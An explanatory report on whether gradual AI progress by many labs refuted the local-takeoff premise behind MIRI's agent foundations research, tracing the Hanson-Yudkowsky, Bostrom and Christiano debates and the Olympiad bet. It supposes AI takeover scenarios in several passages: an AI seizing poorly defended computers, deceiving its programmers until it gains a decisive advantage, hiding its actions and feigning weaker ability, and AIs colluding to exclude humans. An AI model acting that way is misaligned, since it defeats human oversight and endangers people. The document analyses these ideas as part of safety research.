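# Did gradual progress by many AI labs after 2019 refute the local-takeoff premise of agent foundations?

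## What was the local-takeoff premise, and who disputed it?

Agent foundations is mathematical and conceptual research on what rational agents and their goals are. Its researchers want advanced AI to be understandable before anyone builds it. It is part of AI alignment, the broader effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The best-known organization doing this research is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. MIRI was formerly called the Singularity Institute, and for a time it intended to build a powerful AI itself. In 2006, its website asked for money to create a self-improving AI, according to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the debate described below. In *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a record published by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, a participant described turning from strategy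 research to technical research at the beginning of that year.

Agent foundations developed alongside the expectation that one project's AI would suddenly surpass everyone else's. From 2019 on, language models instead improved through frequent releases from many competing developers. Whether that history refutes the expectation depends on exactly what people expected.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. The term is still used this way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) defines takeoff speed as the time from human-level AI to substantially superhuman systems. A local takeoff, also called FOOM, is one in which a single AI or project rapidly outgrows the rest of the world combined. A takeoff can be fast without being local, since the whole world economy might surge within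 a few months with no firm far ahead of the others.

Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blog essay on a later round of the argument, explains why the speed matters to theorists in practice. If the change is sudden, they have to work out a theory of alignment beforehand, without trial and error on real systems. If it is gradual, people can test AIs somewhat weaker than humans, see what goes wrong and involve governments.

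### The debate of 2008

In late 2008, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and co-founder of MIRI, debated local takeoff for several weeks on the blog Overcoming Bias. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. Both thought machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, expected its impact to be almost without precedent, and wanted somebody to work on making it friendly. Hanson thought their largest disagreement was over the chance that one hand-written AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put that chance below 1% and guessed that Yudkowsky put it above 10%. Yudkowsky's stated view was stronger than that guess, since he called a fast, local rise likely at some point in the development of AI.

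Yudkowsky used "fast" to mean "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". By the end of the takeoff, the AI would be far more intelligent than anything else around. It would quickly produce technology that would take humans decades, probably including machines that build things molecule by molecule.

His main reason was recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. Suppose someone gives a capable AI the programming job of finding a better way to store and retrieve memories. If the AI's own memory runs on the old method, it can switch to the new one and start its next job with a better mind. Humans invented writing and science, but they have never been able to redesign their own brains in this way.

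Yudkowsky explained the difference using the example of a bond. If the owner spends the interest every year, total receipts grow linearly, *y* = *mt*. If the owner uses the interest to buy more bonds, the rate of growth depends on the amount already accumulated, d*y*/d*t* = *my*, and the total grows exponentially. Human knowledge already grows in roughly this way, because existing knowledge helps people discover more, but human brains stay the same. An AI that rewrites its own thinking adds another feedback loop, because its research also makes it a better researcher.

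Yudkowsky did not believe that anyone could solve such equations for a real AI, and he drew only a qualitative conclusion: the process should either peter out or explode. An optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, peters out when it is run on its own code, because it gets a single boost of perhaps 50%. Eurisko, an early program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that revised its own rules of thumb, managed a few useful revisions before it stalled. Yudkowsky compared the threshold between the two outcomes to that of a nuclear chain reaction, which fades if each neutron leads to 0.9994 further neutrons and grows if it leads to 1.0006. A gentle takeoff would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he thought very unlikely. He also described a way to cross the threshold that takes almost no cleverness. An AI that was improving itself very slowly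 might take over poorly defended computers on the internet, or rent a great many, and the extra computing power alone might be enough.

Yudkowsky's argument did not depend on a takeoff lasting weeks or hours, though that phrase is often associated with him. He wrote that a takeoff lasting two years would serve just as well, and that "some number of years" of work might come first, to bring the AI to the critical point. Hanson answered that if the AI became visible after one of those two years, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that they were still talking about a local event, and that people have kept secrets for two years before. He expected takeoff to be local because he thought AIs of different designs could hardly share their improvements, so gains would stay where they arose.

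Hanson argued from the history of innovation. He imagined a company called UberTool whose tools could each help improve the others. The company keeps its improvements to itself, uses each new version to build the next, and stays closed until its costs are low enough to suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help them build better computer tools. In 1968 they demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed without ever coming close to displacing anyone. Hanson thought this was because good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually accumulate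 across a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky thought the comparison failed because the feedback loop in Engelbart's laboratory was too weak, since better tools did not give the team better brains. The analogy depends on how closely a better tool resembles a better mind, and he and Hanson disagreed about that resemblance.

Hanson thought historical trends pointed to a transition, sometime in the next century and lasting several years, to a world growth rate a hundred or a thousand times faster. (He also leaned towards brain emulations, computer copies of particular human brains, as the first human-level machines.) But he doubted that one participant would get far ahead of the others, and in his closing post he called locality the real sticking point.

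His argument there distinguished a system's architecture, its most important and least modular features, from its content, the many small modular pieces it holds. If AIs improve mostly by gaining content, and developers share standards and trade content, the whole AI sector might grow very quickly, but it becomes hard to imagine one project "zooming vastly ahead of others". A single project could do that only through a dense run of powerful architectural insights, each strong enough to enable the next. Hanson calculated that twenty insights, each doubling a system's effectiveness, would multiply it about a million times, which he thought was nowhere near enough. He measured capacity by something like economic output, so an AI able to take over a world of some ten billion people would have to be about ten billion times as productive as one person. Even an AI that started level with a human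 would need 33 doublings to reach that level.

Earlier in the exchange, Hanson had also listed what widens or narrows the gap between the best and second-best competitors in a race. It widens when past wins help produce new ones and when quality depends on a few crucial choices, and narrows when competitors share standards, need supplies from each other, or can find out what the others are doing. Farming and industry had produced much smaller gaps between winners and losers than the earliest innovations in life had, and he attributed this mainly to information leaking more easily.

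Yudkowsky summed up the resulting picture as a large and diverse population of specialised AIs that trade knowledge and skills and accelerate together with their owners and the surrounding economy, though none could do so alone. He warned that he might be attacking a straw man, but the summary fits what Hanson wrote a few days later. Yudkowsky objected that it is easier to argue that the AIs will not get ahead of each other than that they will not, as a group, get ahead of humanity, in which case they might agree to leave people out. Hanson thought leaving people out would be harder than it sounds, because the AIs would depend on the same institutions to keep the peace among themselves and would not want to endanger those institutions.

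Others sided with Hanson, with some reservations. A 2013 post on the economics site Econlib argued that superintelligence, if it came at all, would come gradually and in a decentralized way, without a dramatic first-mover advantage. It also expressed surprise that Hanson found superintelligence plausible. Hanson's most influential successor was the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who in 2018 revived and extended the case for slow takeoff, in which AI transforms the economy before it becomes overwhelmingly powerful. According to Astral Codex Ten, Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

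### Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage

*Superintelligence*, the 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that brought these ideas to a wide public, has a chapter on how far ahead one project would have to be to gain a "decisive strategic advantage". Bostrom defined this as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. A holder who used it to gain and keep ultimate power would become what he called a "singleton". The term applies however the holder behaves, and a singleton might interfere very little with anyone.

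In October 2014, an online reading group discussed the chapter in *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014) and tried to quantify the idea. One estimate they discussed was that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become something like 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Christiano, who took part, observed that even this would leave the team with a modest fraction of world output, and that a 1,000-fold rise would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. Another member answered that a project need not own half the economy if it can overpower the right small part of it, such as the armies. Christiano doubted this too, and thought governments were more likely to seize the assets of an economically dominant firm than a productive firm was to get away with stealing the world's resources.

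The group also discussed historical cases. A few hundred Spaniards twice brought down American empires of millions, with much help from local allies and disease. The United States might have dominated the world in the first years of the atomic bomb, but KatjaGrace noted that it was already a large fraction of the world, and that a small group inside the bomb project could hardly have done the same. These cases show that a technological lead can be decisive, but they are weaker evidence that a small project could start from nothing and acquire one.

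Christiano, a leading gradualist, agreed with Bostrom's standard account on one point. If AI's abilities grew fast enough, he thought, whoever controlled it would gain a decisive strategic advantage, and all the more so if few people saw the change coming. Without such rapid change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. So by 2014 their dispute was over whether changes that fast would happen.

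### Five claims in one premise

"Local takeoff" covers several claims that the participants often argued for together. The claims are easier to test separately, and this report discusses them under later questions.

1. A few insights and modest computing power suffice. Yudkowsky guessed in 2008, with what he called no real numbers behind it, that a mind roughly as formidable as a human's could run on a desktop computer of the day, or perhaps one from 1996. What the most capable systems have cost to build, and where their gains came from, bears on this.
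2. Capability jumps instead of climbing. A jump of the relevant kind is a discontinuity, one far larger than the earlier trend would predict for that interval. Testing for it takes a measure of capability that covers many years of systems.
3. One project leaves the others behind. Here the evidence is the distance between the leading developer and its rivals, and how long a lead lasts.
4. The world is little changed beforehand. On this claim there is no long period in which weaker AI remakes the economy and puts everyone on notice. Christiano's slow takeoff is its direct denial.
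5. The leader can then decide the outcome. The lead, in other words, amounts to a decisive strategic advantage.

The claims support one another, but some could be true while others are false. If a few insights are enough, a small team could find them and keep them secret, which makes the third and fourth claims more plausible. But one project might also leave the others behind because AI is so expensive that only that project can pay for it, in which case the third claim would be true and the first false. Capability could jump at every developer within the same few months if they all relied on the same published methods. And even after AI had transformed the world and governments were watching closely, one developer's final stretch of progress could still put it too far ahead for anyone to catch up.

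The fifth claim is harder to test in advance than the others, because a decisive advantage leaves no evidence until somebody has it. The other claims concern costs, capability trends, gaps between developers and economic change, all of which can be observed before any AI is strong enough to dominate the world.

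## How much of agent foundations depended on a local takeoff?

The argument that leads from local takeoff to agent foundations has four steps:

1. Takeoff will be fast and local.
2. One AI system will therefore settle the outcome for everyone.
3. That system has to be safe from the start, because nobody will be able to correct it afterwards.
4. Researchers therefore need a theory of such systems before anyone builds one.

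MIRI's plan for using its research relied heavily on this argument, but the research itself relied on it much less, because the argument's later steps have other support. Only the claim that one system settles the outcome requires a local takeoff. Even a very fast takeoff would not put one system in charge if a dozen projects went through it together.

The need for safety from the start follows from the weaker assumption that people could not undo some failures. If five companies had similar AIs that together became able to overpower humanity and then turned against people, the result would be as final as if one company's AI had done it alone. The critical first try is the first time an AI able to overpower humanity must be safe, and whether there is one depends on how strong AI is compared with people. One developer's lead over another matters only indirectly. If many AIs are about equally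 strong, the others might restrain one that misbehaves, much as Hanson expected shared institutions to do. Yudkowsky worried that AIs might agree among themselves to leave people out, which would remove that protection even if none of them had a lead.

Developing theory in advance is necessary only if experience with weaker AIs cannot teach people enough to get the first dangerous one right. Gradual progress matters here because it gives researchers years of practice on systems that cannot yet overpower anyone. How much this practice helps depends on whether methods that work on weaker AIs keep working on stronger ones. MIRI thinks they may well not, so people would still face a critical first try even after gradual progress. Agent foundations also assumed that there would be enough time to develop the theory, which later became a bigger problem for MIRI than the assumption of a local takeoff.

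### What the 2014 agenda argued

MIRI released its technical research agenda on 23 December 2014 (*Our new technical research agenda overview*, 2014). In the agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) asked how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, how to specify good goals formally, and how to make the agent help its programmers fix their mistakes. Most of the problems they thought researchers could already work on fell under the first question, which they called "highly reliable agent designs". These problems included how an agent should model a world that contains it, and how it should reason about logical consequences it has not had time to work out.

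Soares and Fallenstein argued that theory was needed because testing has limits. They cited an experiment by Bird and Layzell in which a genetic algorithm was supposed to make an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. The algorithm instead used the tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. It would never have found this solution in a simulation that included only the features that seemed relevant. A superintelligent system might find plans much further beyond its programmers' imagination, so even after extensive testing, people would be relying on a gut feeling about how it would behave outside the tests. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a formal understanding of what problem the system was meant to solve and why it should be expected to solve it. They thought the second part would have to wait for real systems, but theorists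 could start on the first.

Soares and Fallenstein took computer chess as their model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows by necessity from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an idealized player that searches the tree of possible moves and replies. Nobody can build the full tree, but programmers could now see what their practical shortcuts had to approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar idealized description of general intelligence, and thought that where mistakes can kill people "it is crucial that the theory come first".

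This reasoning does not require one project to be ahead of the others and would apply equally to a hundred laboratories building similar systems. It also did not include a forecast of when smarter-than-human systems would arrive, since the two researchers expected the work to help whether that took ten years or a hundred.

"Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests" referred to the intelligence explosion when explaining its choice of problems. It cited the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 described how self-improving machines could set off a feedback loop. Its argument was that if AIs will eventually do much of the research, people should concentrate on the parts they cannot safely hand over. A capable AI would have its own reasons to improve computer vision, because better vision would help it model the world. But an AI with an incentive to manipulate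 its programmers could hardly be trusted to design AIs that accept correction, a property called corrigibility. This argument assumes that AIs will do AI research, which could happen in one laboratory or across a whole industry.

Recursive self-improvement matters most to Vingean reflection, the problem of how an agent can reason reliably about agents smarter than itself, named after the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge. If a parent AI could work out everything its successor would do, the successor would not be smarter. The parent therefore needs general reasons to trust its successor, and these are surprisingly hard to establish in formal logic.

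Suppose the successor will act only when it can prove that an action is safe. To approve the successor, the parent has to know that whatever the successor proves is true. If both use the same logical system, the parent has to trust that system's proofs in general, including its own. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, makes this a problem. If a system proves □φ → φ for some statement φ, where □φ means "the system can prove φ", then it also proves φ. A system that proved □φ → φ for every statement would therefore prove every statement, including false ones. Soares and Fallenstein reported partial solutions in toy models and found that many of the same obstacles carry over to early probabilistic logics. The problem would be the same whether one company or ten had AIs designing their successors.

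Some parts of the agenda come closer to the local-takeoff picture. Soares and Fallenstein warned that if programmers punished an AI for trying to take control, it might deceive and placate them until it found a way to gain a decisive advantage. They also worried that total control over a superintelligent system would give a few people unprecedented power. In both warnings they assumed that a single system could become extremely powerful, though they didn't specify its lead over other AIs. But they also considered competition between several developers. They feared that the practical knowledge needed to start an intelligence explosion might arrive before the theory needed for safety, leaving "teams" with incentives to cut corners.

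MIRI renamed the agenda in July 2016. The revised version, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, mentions the intelligence explosion only in a footnote. It makes almost the same central claim as before, that designing an aligned system has theoretical prerequisites "over and above what is required to design misaligned systems". If that claim is true, it is true regardless of the number of developers.

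An early reader raised a more relevant objection in a comment on *MIRI's technical research agenda*, doubting that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before advanced capabilities existed. The reader thought safety theory and capabilities had to develop together, and had found even a primitive prototype immensely valuable for thinking about safety. Gradual progress strengthens this objection considerably because it supplies the prototypes. MIRI also had a second agenda, Taylor (2016), which explored eight research areas for aligning advanced machine-learning systems. Many of these areas already interested the wider field.

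Soares came closer to relying on a decisive advantage in MIRI's *Four Background Claims* (2015), which explained the institute's mission to a general audience. He expected systems more intelligent than humans to be better able to shape their surroundings, and so possibly to have much more control over the future. He considered the objection, close to Hanson's view, that no AI could ever outcompete humanity as a whole because the world is too competitive and machines would have to join the human economy. Soares agreed that an AI would at first have strong incentives to join the economy, but asked what would happen if it gained "a strong technological or strategic advantage". A group of AIs could also gain such an advantage over humanity, so even this answer does not strictly require one project to get far ahead of the others.

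### The plan to build Friendly AI

MIRI's ideas about who would use the theory depended much more on locality. Wei Dai had argued with Yudkowsky about these ideas since 2004, and did so again in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025). Dai described MIRI's plan of around 2013 as building a world-altering Friendly AI, MIRI's early name for a superintelligent AI whose goals are good for humanity. He argued that people could have seen at the time that the plan was bad even if alignment turned out to be technically easy.

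The plan relied on new and controversial views about what morality is, and Dai thought nobody should build such views into a powerful AI on a deadline. He also doubted that a small team could find every hidden safety problem. Even in cryptography, where the whole field can examine published security proofs, researchers have learned years later that a proof rested on a false assumption about what an attacker could do. A small team working quickly and in secret would face a much harder problem with far less outside checking. Success would also have given a small group world-altering power that most people would not have wanted it to have. Finally, Dai thought the plan had encouraged others, including DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race, which would mean that MIRI helped create the crowded field its plan was least suited to.

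The AI researcher Steven Byrnes replied, partly as devil's advocate, that Dai had treated two decisions as one: trying to build Friendly AI, and telling people loudly that superintelligence was coming. Byrnes thought the second might have sped up the race, but doubted that DeepMind's founders ever saw MIRI as a competitor. He also argued that a very bad plan can still be better than the alternatives. In his view, superintelligence depends more on ideas than on computing power, so somebody will eventually build it, and a large public project would face most of the same problems. This defence depends on a few insights and modest computing power being enough, because governments have a much better chance of controlling who builds superintelligence if it requires enormous data centers.

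Another commenter thought a team could reasonably try to solve alignment, then build nothing if it failed. Dai answered that overconfidence is hard to avoid, and that Yudkowsky had been overconfident on several philosophical questions. He thought MIRI itself might well have destroyed the world if its ideas had come close to working.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where Dai posted, disputed whether building the AI had been MIRI's main plan. Over roughly a decade of regular contact, he had seen MIRI's researchers try to make technical progress, build a field, and improve the judgement of key decision-makers. He saw a large difference between trying to take over the world and advising whoever builds a powerful AI on how to use it. Dai replied that he was referring to a debate more than twelve years earlier, and he softened his description of the plan after the discussion. Their accounts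 may describe different periods. One participant recalled a deliberate switch around 2016, from an AI that would pursue humanity's deeper wishes on its behalf to a limited AI that would do only the science and engineering needed to stabilize the world.

The limited AI would perform what MIRI called a pivotal act, a single intervention big enough to end the immediate danger from other AI projects. The standard example is melting all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. Dai objected that everyone would start making new GPUs the next day.

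Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, explained in the same discussion that a deliberately limited AI had seemed strong enough because people at MIRI expected a much larger FOOM than Christiano did. With so large a lead over everyone else, the system would not have to be "competitive" and could be far less efficient than its designers knew how to make it. Of all the arguments connected with MIRI's work, this one depends most directly on locality, because a developer with rivals a few months behind cannot give up much capability for safety and still expect to act before them.

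By 2017 MIRI had published a version of this plan. It called for a project with good security, a commitment to the common good, and enough of a lead to spend substantial time on safety. MIRI did not think any existing project met these conditions, and it left open whether the developer would be a small startup or a large multinational collaboration. Its own research was meant to steer the field towards designs that people could understand and align. The plan therefore required a careful developer with a large lead, though not necessarily MIRI itself.

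### Was the research about agency in general?

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician on MIRI's agent foundations team, has argued that the research never depended on one picture of AI. He divides its history into three eras: Eliezer Yudkowsky's (2001 to 2013), Benya Fallenstein's (2014 to 2016) and his own (from 2017). Almost all the people changed from one era to the next, but he thinks all three groups were roughly studying agents in general, whatever those agents are made of.

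As evidence, Garrabrant pointed to the agents MIRI studied that make decisions by searching for proofs. In his view, real agents looked nothing like them, and MIRI used them because they were the models it could prove things about. He thought a group interested in one particular kind of AI would have rejected them, whereas critics often took them as a sign that MIRI expected future AI to work by formal logic. He also recalled that *Embedded Agency*, a well-known account of the programme that he co-wrote, did not mention AI at all before editing.

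On locality, Garrabrant conceded that early MIRI may have had a slight bias towards agents resembling Bostrom's singleton over widely distributed systems. He had come to think that theorists need to understand distributed systems too, because realistic singletons follow many of the same rules.

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher who endorses Garrabrant's programme, agreed that a general theory of agency was always in the background, but doubted that it had been the main goal for most of MIRI's history. He argued that someone aiming directly at a general theory would want it to cover the bacterium *E. coli*, and that much of MIRI's work on self-trust and proofs would barely apply to it. He thought MIRI had concentrated on reflection, meaning agents that reason about themselves. Garrabrant accepted that this might be the real difference between them, and asked whether reflection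 would be central to FOOM. Wentworth expected that it would, but thought reflection would be easier to analyze once researchers understood simpler agents.

Garrabrant reported his own motives for the most recent era and inferred other people's for the earlier ones, so his evidence is strongest for the years after 2017. On both accounts, the content of the research was largely independent of whether takeoff would be local. The expectation of a self-improving AI probably influenced which problems MIRI tried first, and it would help explain why so much attention went to whether an AI could trust its successor.

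### Why MIRI changed course

Agent foundations was MIRI's main focus for only a few years. According to its mission and strategy update (MIRI 2024), MIRI concentrated from 2013 on this research and on getting a wider alignment field started, then turned in 2017 to new research directions that involved much more engineering. In December 2020 Soares wrote that this new work had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue. MIRI kept supporting agent foundations on a smaller scale without trying to expand the team.

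In 2023 MIRI began to prioritize policy and public communication, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, because it had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI language models released in 2022 and 2023, had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, and made it seem more plausible that world-destroying AI would need few or no further algorithmic advances. Most of its researchers took part in a poll that autumn, and their median estimate was that human-level AI was nine years away. MIRI had also found politicians and the public more willing to discuss extinction than expected. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) repeated the main reasons: growing pessimism about solving alignment in time, and relatively more hope for agreements between governments.

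Not everyone at MIRI supported the change. Lisa Thiergart, a staff member, wrote in the strategy update that research was MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term. She wanted MIRI to use its agent foundations experience for work that could support regulation, such as safety standards.

MIRI's agent foundations team left at the end of June 2024 to continue as independent researchers. MIRI explained that AI capabilities had progressed rapidly and that Soares and Yudkowsky increasingly doubted such research would produce important results in time. Its leaders had first considered changing the team's focus or hosting it as a separately funded group. Abram Demski, a team member, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had been out of work for a little over a month, and asked readers to support his research directly. Later that year, a member of MIRI's communications team told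 Roko, a poster on the Effective Altruism Forum, that MIRI still did some alignment research, "though much less than before". By June 2026, MIRI's public work included AI StopWatch, a daily commentary on AI news that its *Announcing* (2026) describes as covering jobs, robots and privacy as well as extinction.

MIRI's leaders gave up on agent foundations because they thought AI was arriving too fast for the theory to be ready. In these explanations, they did not mention evidence about the shape of takeoff. They did not write that gradual progress had made theory unnecessary, or that competition among many labs had shown their picture of the future to be wrong. The programme's decline is therefore poor evidence that they had changed their minds about takeoff, though this does not show that they were right about it.

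Gradual progress might give agent foundations a new use. One reader of MIRI's announcement had drafted an open letter against dropping the team, arguing that AI systems might soon be able to help with alignment research and that this kind of theory should be ready by then. Human experts could then direct the AIs' work and check the results. This would require a period when AIs were useful researchers but not yet too powerful to control, and a takeoff lasting hours or weeks would leave almost no time for it.

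## What did each side predict for the years before superintelligence?

Christiano's February 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds" was about how long people would live with weaker AIs. Both sides expected explosive change once superintelligent AI existed, so Christiano thought they mainly disagreed about the years before it. He expected weaker AI to transform the world before superintelligence arrived, so that people would be planning for powerful AI while "everything is already going crazy". He thought believers in fast takeoff were planning for a world much like that of 2018, except that somebody was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. That picture is the fourth claim in the local-takeoff premise.

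### Christiano's doubling test

Christiano defined slow takeoff in economic terms. He predicted that world output would double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubled within a single year, and that an eight-year doubling would similarly precede a two-year one. According to Astral Codex Ten, world output now doubles about every 25 years, or grows roughly 3% a year. Doubling in four years takes about 19% a year, so even a "slow" takeoff would be far faster than any past growth of the world economy. Christiano also thought an intelligence explosion was very likely, but he expected growth to spend some years between ordinary and explosive rates first.

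Christiano argued that a worse version of something is easier to build than a good one, and that a somewhat worse version of a world-changing AI would still have almost as large an impact. He therefore expected somebody to build the worse version first and the world to notice. He thought technology had usually developed this way, with nuclear weapons the biggest exception. He applied the same reasoning to recursive self-improvement, predicting that an AI that was mediocre at improving itself would come before any AI that was great at it. In 2021 he argued that if one AI could complete a takeoff in a day, then years earlier there would have been an AI that could complete one in a month, and the takeoff would have come from that earlier AI.

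The hardest historical case for Christiano is the evolution of humans from apes. Chimpanzees have brains similar to ours but far less than a tenth of our effect on the world. The step from apes to humans took seven million of the roughly 500 million years of animal evolution. Astral Codex Ten scaled that step to the history of AI since 1955 and got about one year. A chimp-level AI probably couldn't double the economy, so if AI followed that pattern, takeoff would be fast by Christiano's test.

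Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so it left easy improvements in those abilities unused, whereas AI companies want useful products and will find such improvements early. Astral Codex Ten compared evolution to a company that forgot to set up a sales department and then sold millions of units as soon as it had one. Yudkowsky answered that the human case is still evidence about which designs are possible, because evolution selected human brains for chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans, and those brains were general enough to build nuclear plants. Christiano's reply makes the evolution of humans from apes weak evidence about AI companies, but it does not rule out a small design change with equally wide effects.

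### What Yudkowsky and Christiano would commit to

In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through the essay line by line in a chat and then argued with Christiano for several hours. He expected world output to keep growing at about its usual rate until everybody suddenly died. He did not expect a period of 3,000% growth, or any period when people noticed the economy taking off.

Yudkowsky accepted that every powerful AI would have a precursor with most of the same technology, but he denied that the precursor would have most of the same effects. He again used the example of the first nuclear pile, which produced very little power an hour before it became critical, even though it was almost critical by then. He argued that an AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing from its operators would have good reason to behave well and wait, while one that could hide everything could act. The two systems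 might be developed only hours apart.

He also thought regulation would keep AI's effects from showing up in economic statistics. He pointed out that people can already design a vaccine in a day and that most of the remaining time is spent getting permission to sell it, so an AI that designed one in an hour would add almost nothing to output. Astral Codex Ten also reports his argument that an AI planning to take over might pretend to be less capable than it was, which would keep growth low until it no longer needed to pretend.

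In a related discussion, Christiano put the probability of slow takeoff at 70%. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, thought Yudkowsky would put the four-year doubling at "far less than 30%", because AI would have to become good enough to double the economy without becoming superintelligent within the next four years, somebody would have to choose to use it that way, and governments would have to let them. Yudkowsky confirmed this account. This is one of the few rough numbers the local side gave for the years before superintelligence.

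Christiano was more specific. He expected AI to become gradually more useful in one field after another, and to move slowly through the range of human ability on many tasks. Around when AI matched people, he thought its usefulness might double in about a year rather than in weeks. He expected investment to rise until anyone trying to get ahead had to compete with an industry that had spent trillions of dollars on research, and he guessed that AI revenues would also be in the trillions by then. Yudkowsky said all this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. He agreed that if AI visibly pushed world growth to 10% a year, this would look like the start of what he called "Paul's Prophecy".

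These forecasts reflected a disagreement about secrets, a term Yudkowsky borrowed from the investor Peter Thiel for things that people could find out but few yet know. Christiano thought there could be no large secret about how to build powerful AI. In his view, everyone can see which approaches pay, so nobody gets to spend a billion dollars on the crucial one before anyone else has spent a hundred million. Yudkowsky thought important inventions often came from places where few people were investing. His examples included the Wright brothers' aeroplane and AlphaGo, the Go-playing program that DeepMind built with a fairly small team and unusually good hardware.

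Yudkowsky allowed that dozens of companies might pursue the same path to powerful AI. He thought this fit the history of technology he knew less well, and he expected everyone to die in that case too. The language-model industry looks much more like this scenario. If language models lead to superintelligence, Christiano described the years before it better. But if some other method does, these companies might be pursuing the wrong one, as Yudkowsky worried.

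### Why they could hardly find a bet

Christiano complained that Yudkowsky kept describing people with Christiano's views as caught "flat-footed" by events that Yudkowsky had not predicted himself. Yudkowsky was more confident about what happens after an AI has become far more capable than people. He mostly thought that many things could happen in the years before that.

Christiano and Yudkowsky tried using Codex, a code-writing model that OpenAI had just released, as a test case. Christiano guessed that it would quickly reach a value of something under $10 million a year, then double every year. Yudkowsky said he might take "literally anything else but that", but that he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it improved massively within two and programmers everywhere adopted it. Christiano thought someone with such a wide range of expectations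 should lose a little credit each time the boring outcome happened. They never agreed on a way to score the predictions, partly because a company's income also depends on its competitors and on how quickly customers change their habits.

Money was the obvious measure for comparing the two sides' predictions, but regulation made it useless for that. Christiano mainly learned from the conversation that Yudkowsky thought someone might come from nowhere with an AI that ended the world, but did not predict that anyone would do so with an AI that earned a fortune. Measuring progress directly didn't help either, because Yudkowsky doubted there was any meaningful quantity to measure.

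Yudkowsky later named three things he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own: fairly ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, $10 trillion spent on training a single AI model, and the world economy doubling in four years before the world ended. Christiano did not expect many such programmers, and thought $10 trillion would be spent that way only after people had faced the main danger from AI. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but Yudkowsky could hardly win such a bet until the world was about to end, when he would have little chance to collect.

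This asymmetry is partly built into the two views. Someone who predicts years of visible change can be proved wrong at any time during those years, while a prediction of a sudden break becomes a little less credible each year without one and can't be proved right until the break happens.

### The Mathematical Olympiad bet

The one clear disagreement Christiano and Yudkowsky found was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which the world's best school students attempt six very hard problems. Christiano first gave an AI a 4% chance of winning a gold medal by 2025. He raised his estimate to 8% after looking through the previous ten years' exams and deciding that machines might solve more of the problems than he had assumed. Yudkowsky said at least 16%, after learning that forecasters on the site Metaculus also estimated about 8%.

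Christiano recorded the terms in early 2022, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Yudkowsky would win if an AI built before the competition could earn gold in any year from 2022 to 2025, within the usual time limits. Christiano repeated this condition in a comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a question on the prediction site Manifold, because some earlier messages had referred to the end of 2025 instead. No money was involved. The stake was "1 bit of epistemic credit", meaning a doubling of Yudkowsky's weight relative to Christiano's for anyone who had trusted them equally:

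- If an AI won gold, the ratio of their probabilities was 0.16/0.08 = 2, which is one bit in Yudkowsky's favour.
- If no AI did, the ratio was 0.92/0.84 ≈ 1.1, about an eighth of a bit in Christiano's favour.

Christiano later withdrew the suggestion that readers should actually double anyone's weight, since neither of them had thought about the question for long.

Yudkowsky won the bet in 2025, the last year it covered. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, reported that Google DeepMind's system solved five of the six problems perfectly and scored 35 points out of 42. It worked in ordinary language and finished within the competition's time limit, and the Olympiad's coordinators graded its answers. OpenAI also reached gold-medal level that July without officially entering, as Axios reported in *Google and OpenAI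 are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). The Manifold question resolved to yes, with Christiano's agreement.

Before the result, Christiano had written that a gold medal would raise his probability of hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that engineering effort and social factors limit AI progress more than the gradual growth of models does. By his own rule, losing the bet was substantial evidence against his view. But he had also given reasons to expect little evidence from the bet. Machine theorem proving had almost no earlier trend to extrapolate, few people had invested in it, and it mattered little to the economy, whereas his case for smooth progress was about crowded, well-funded fields.

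The way the bet was won also supports local takeoff less than the result itself does. In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems reached the silver-medal standard with 28 points, though they needed experts to translate the problems into formal languages and took two or three days. Gold came a year later, when two rival companies reached it in the same month. The bet showed that mathematical ability arrived sooner than Christiano expected, but it didn't test whether one project would get far ahead of the others.

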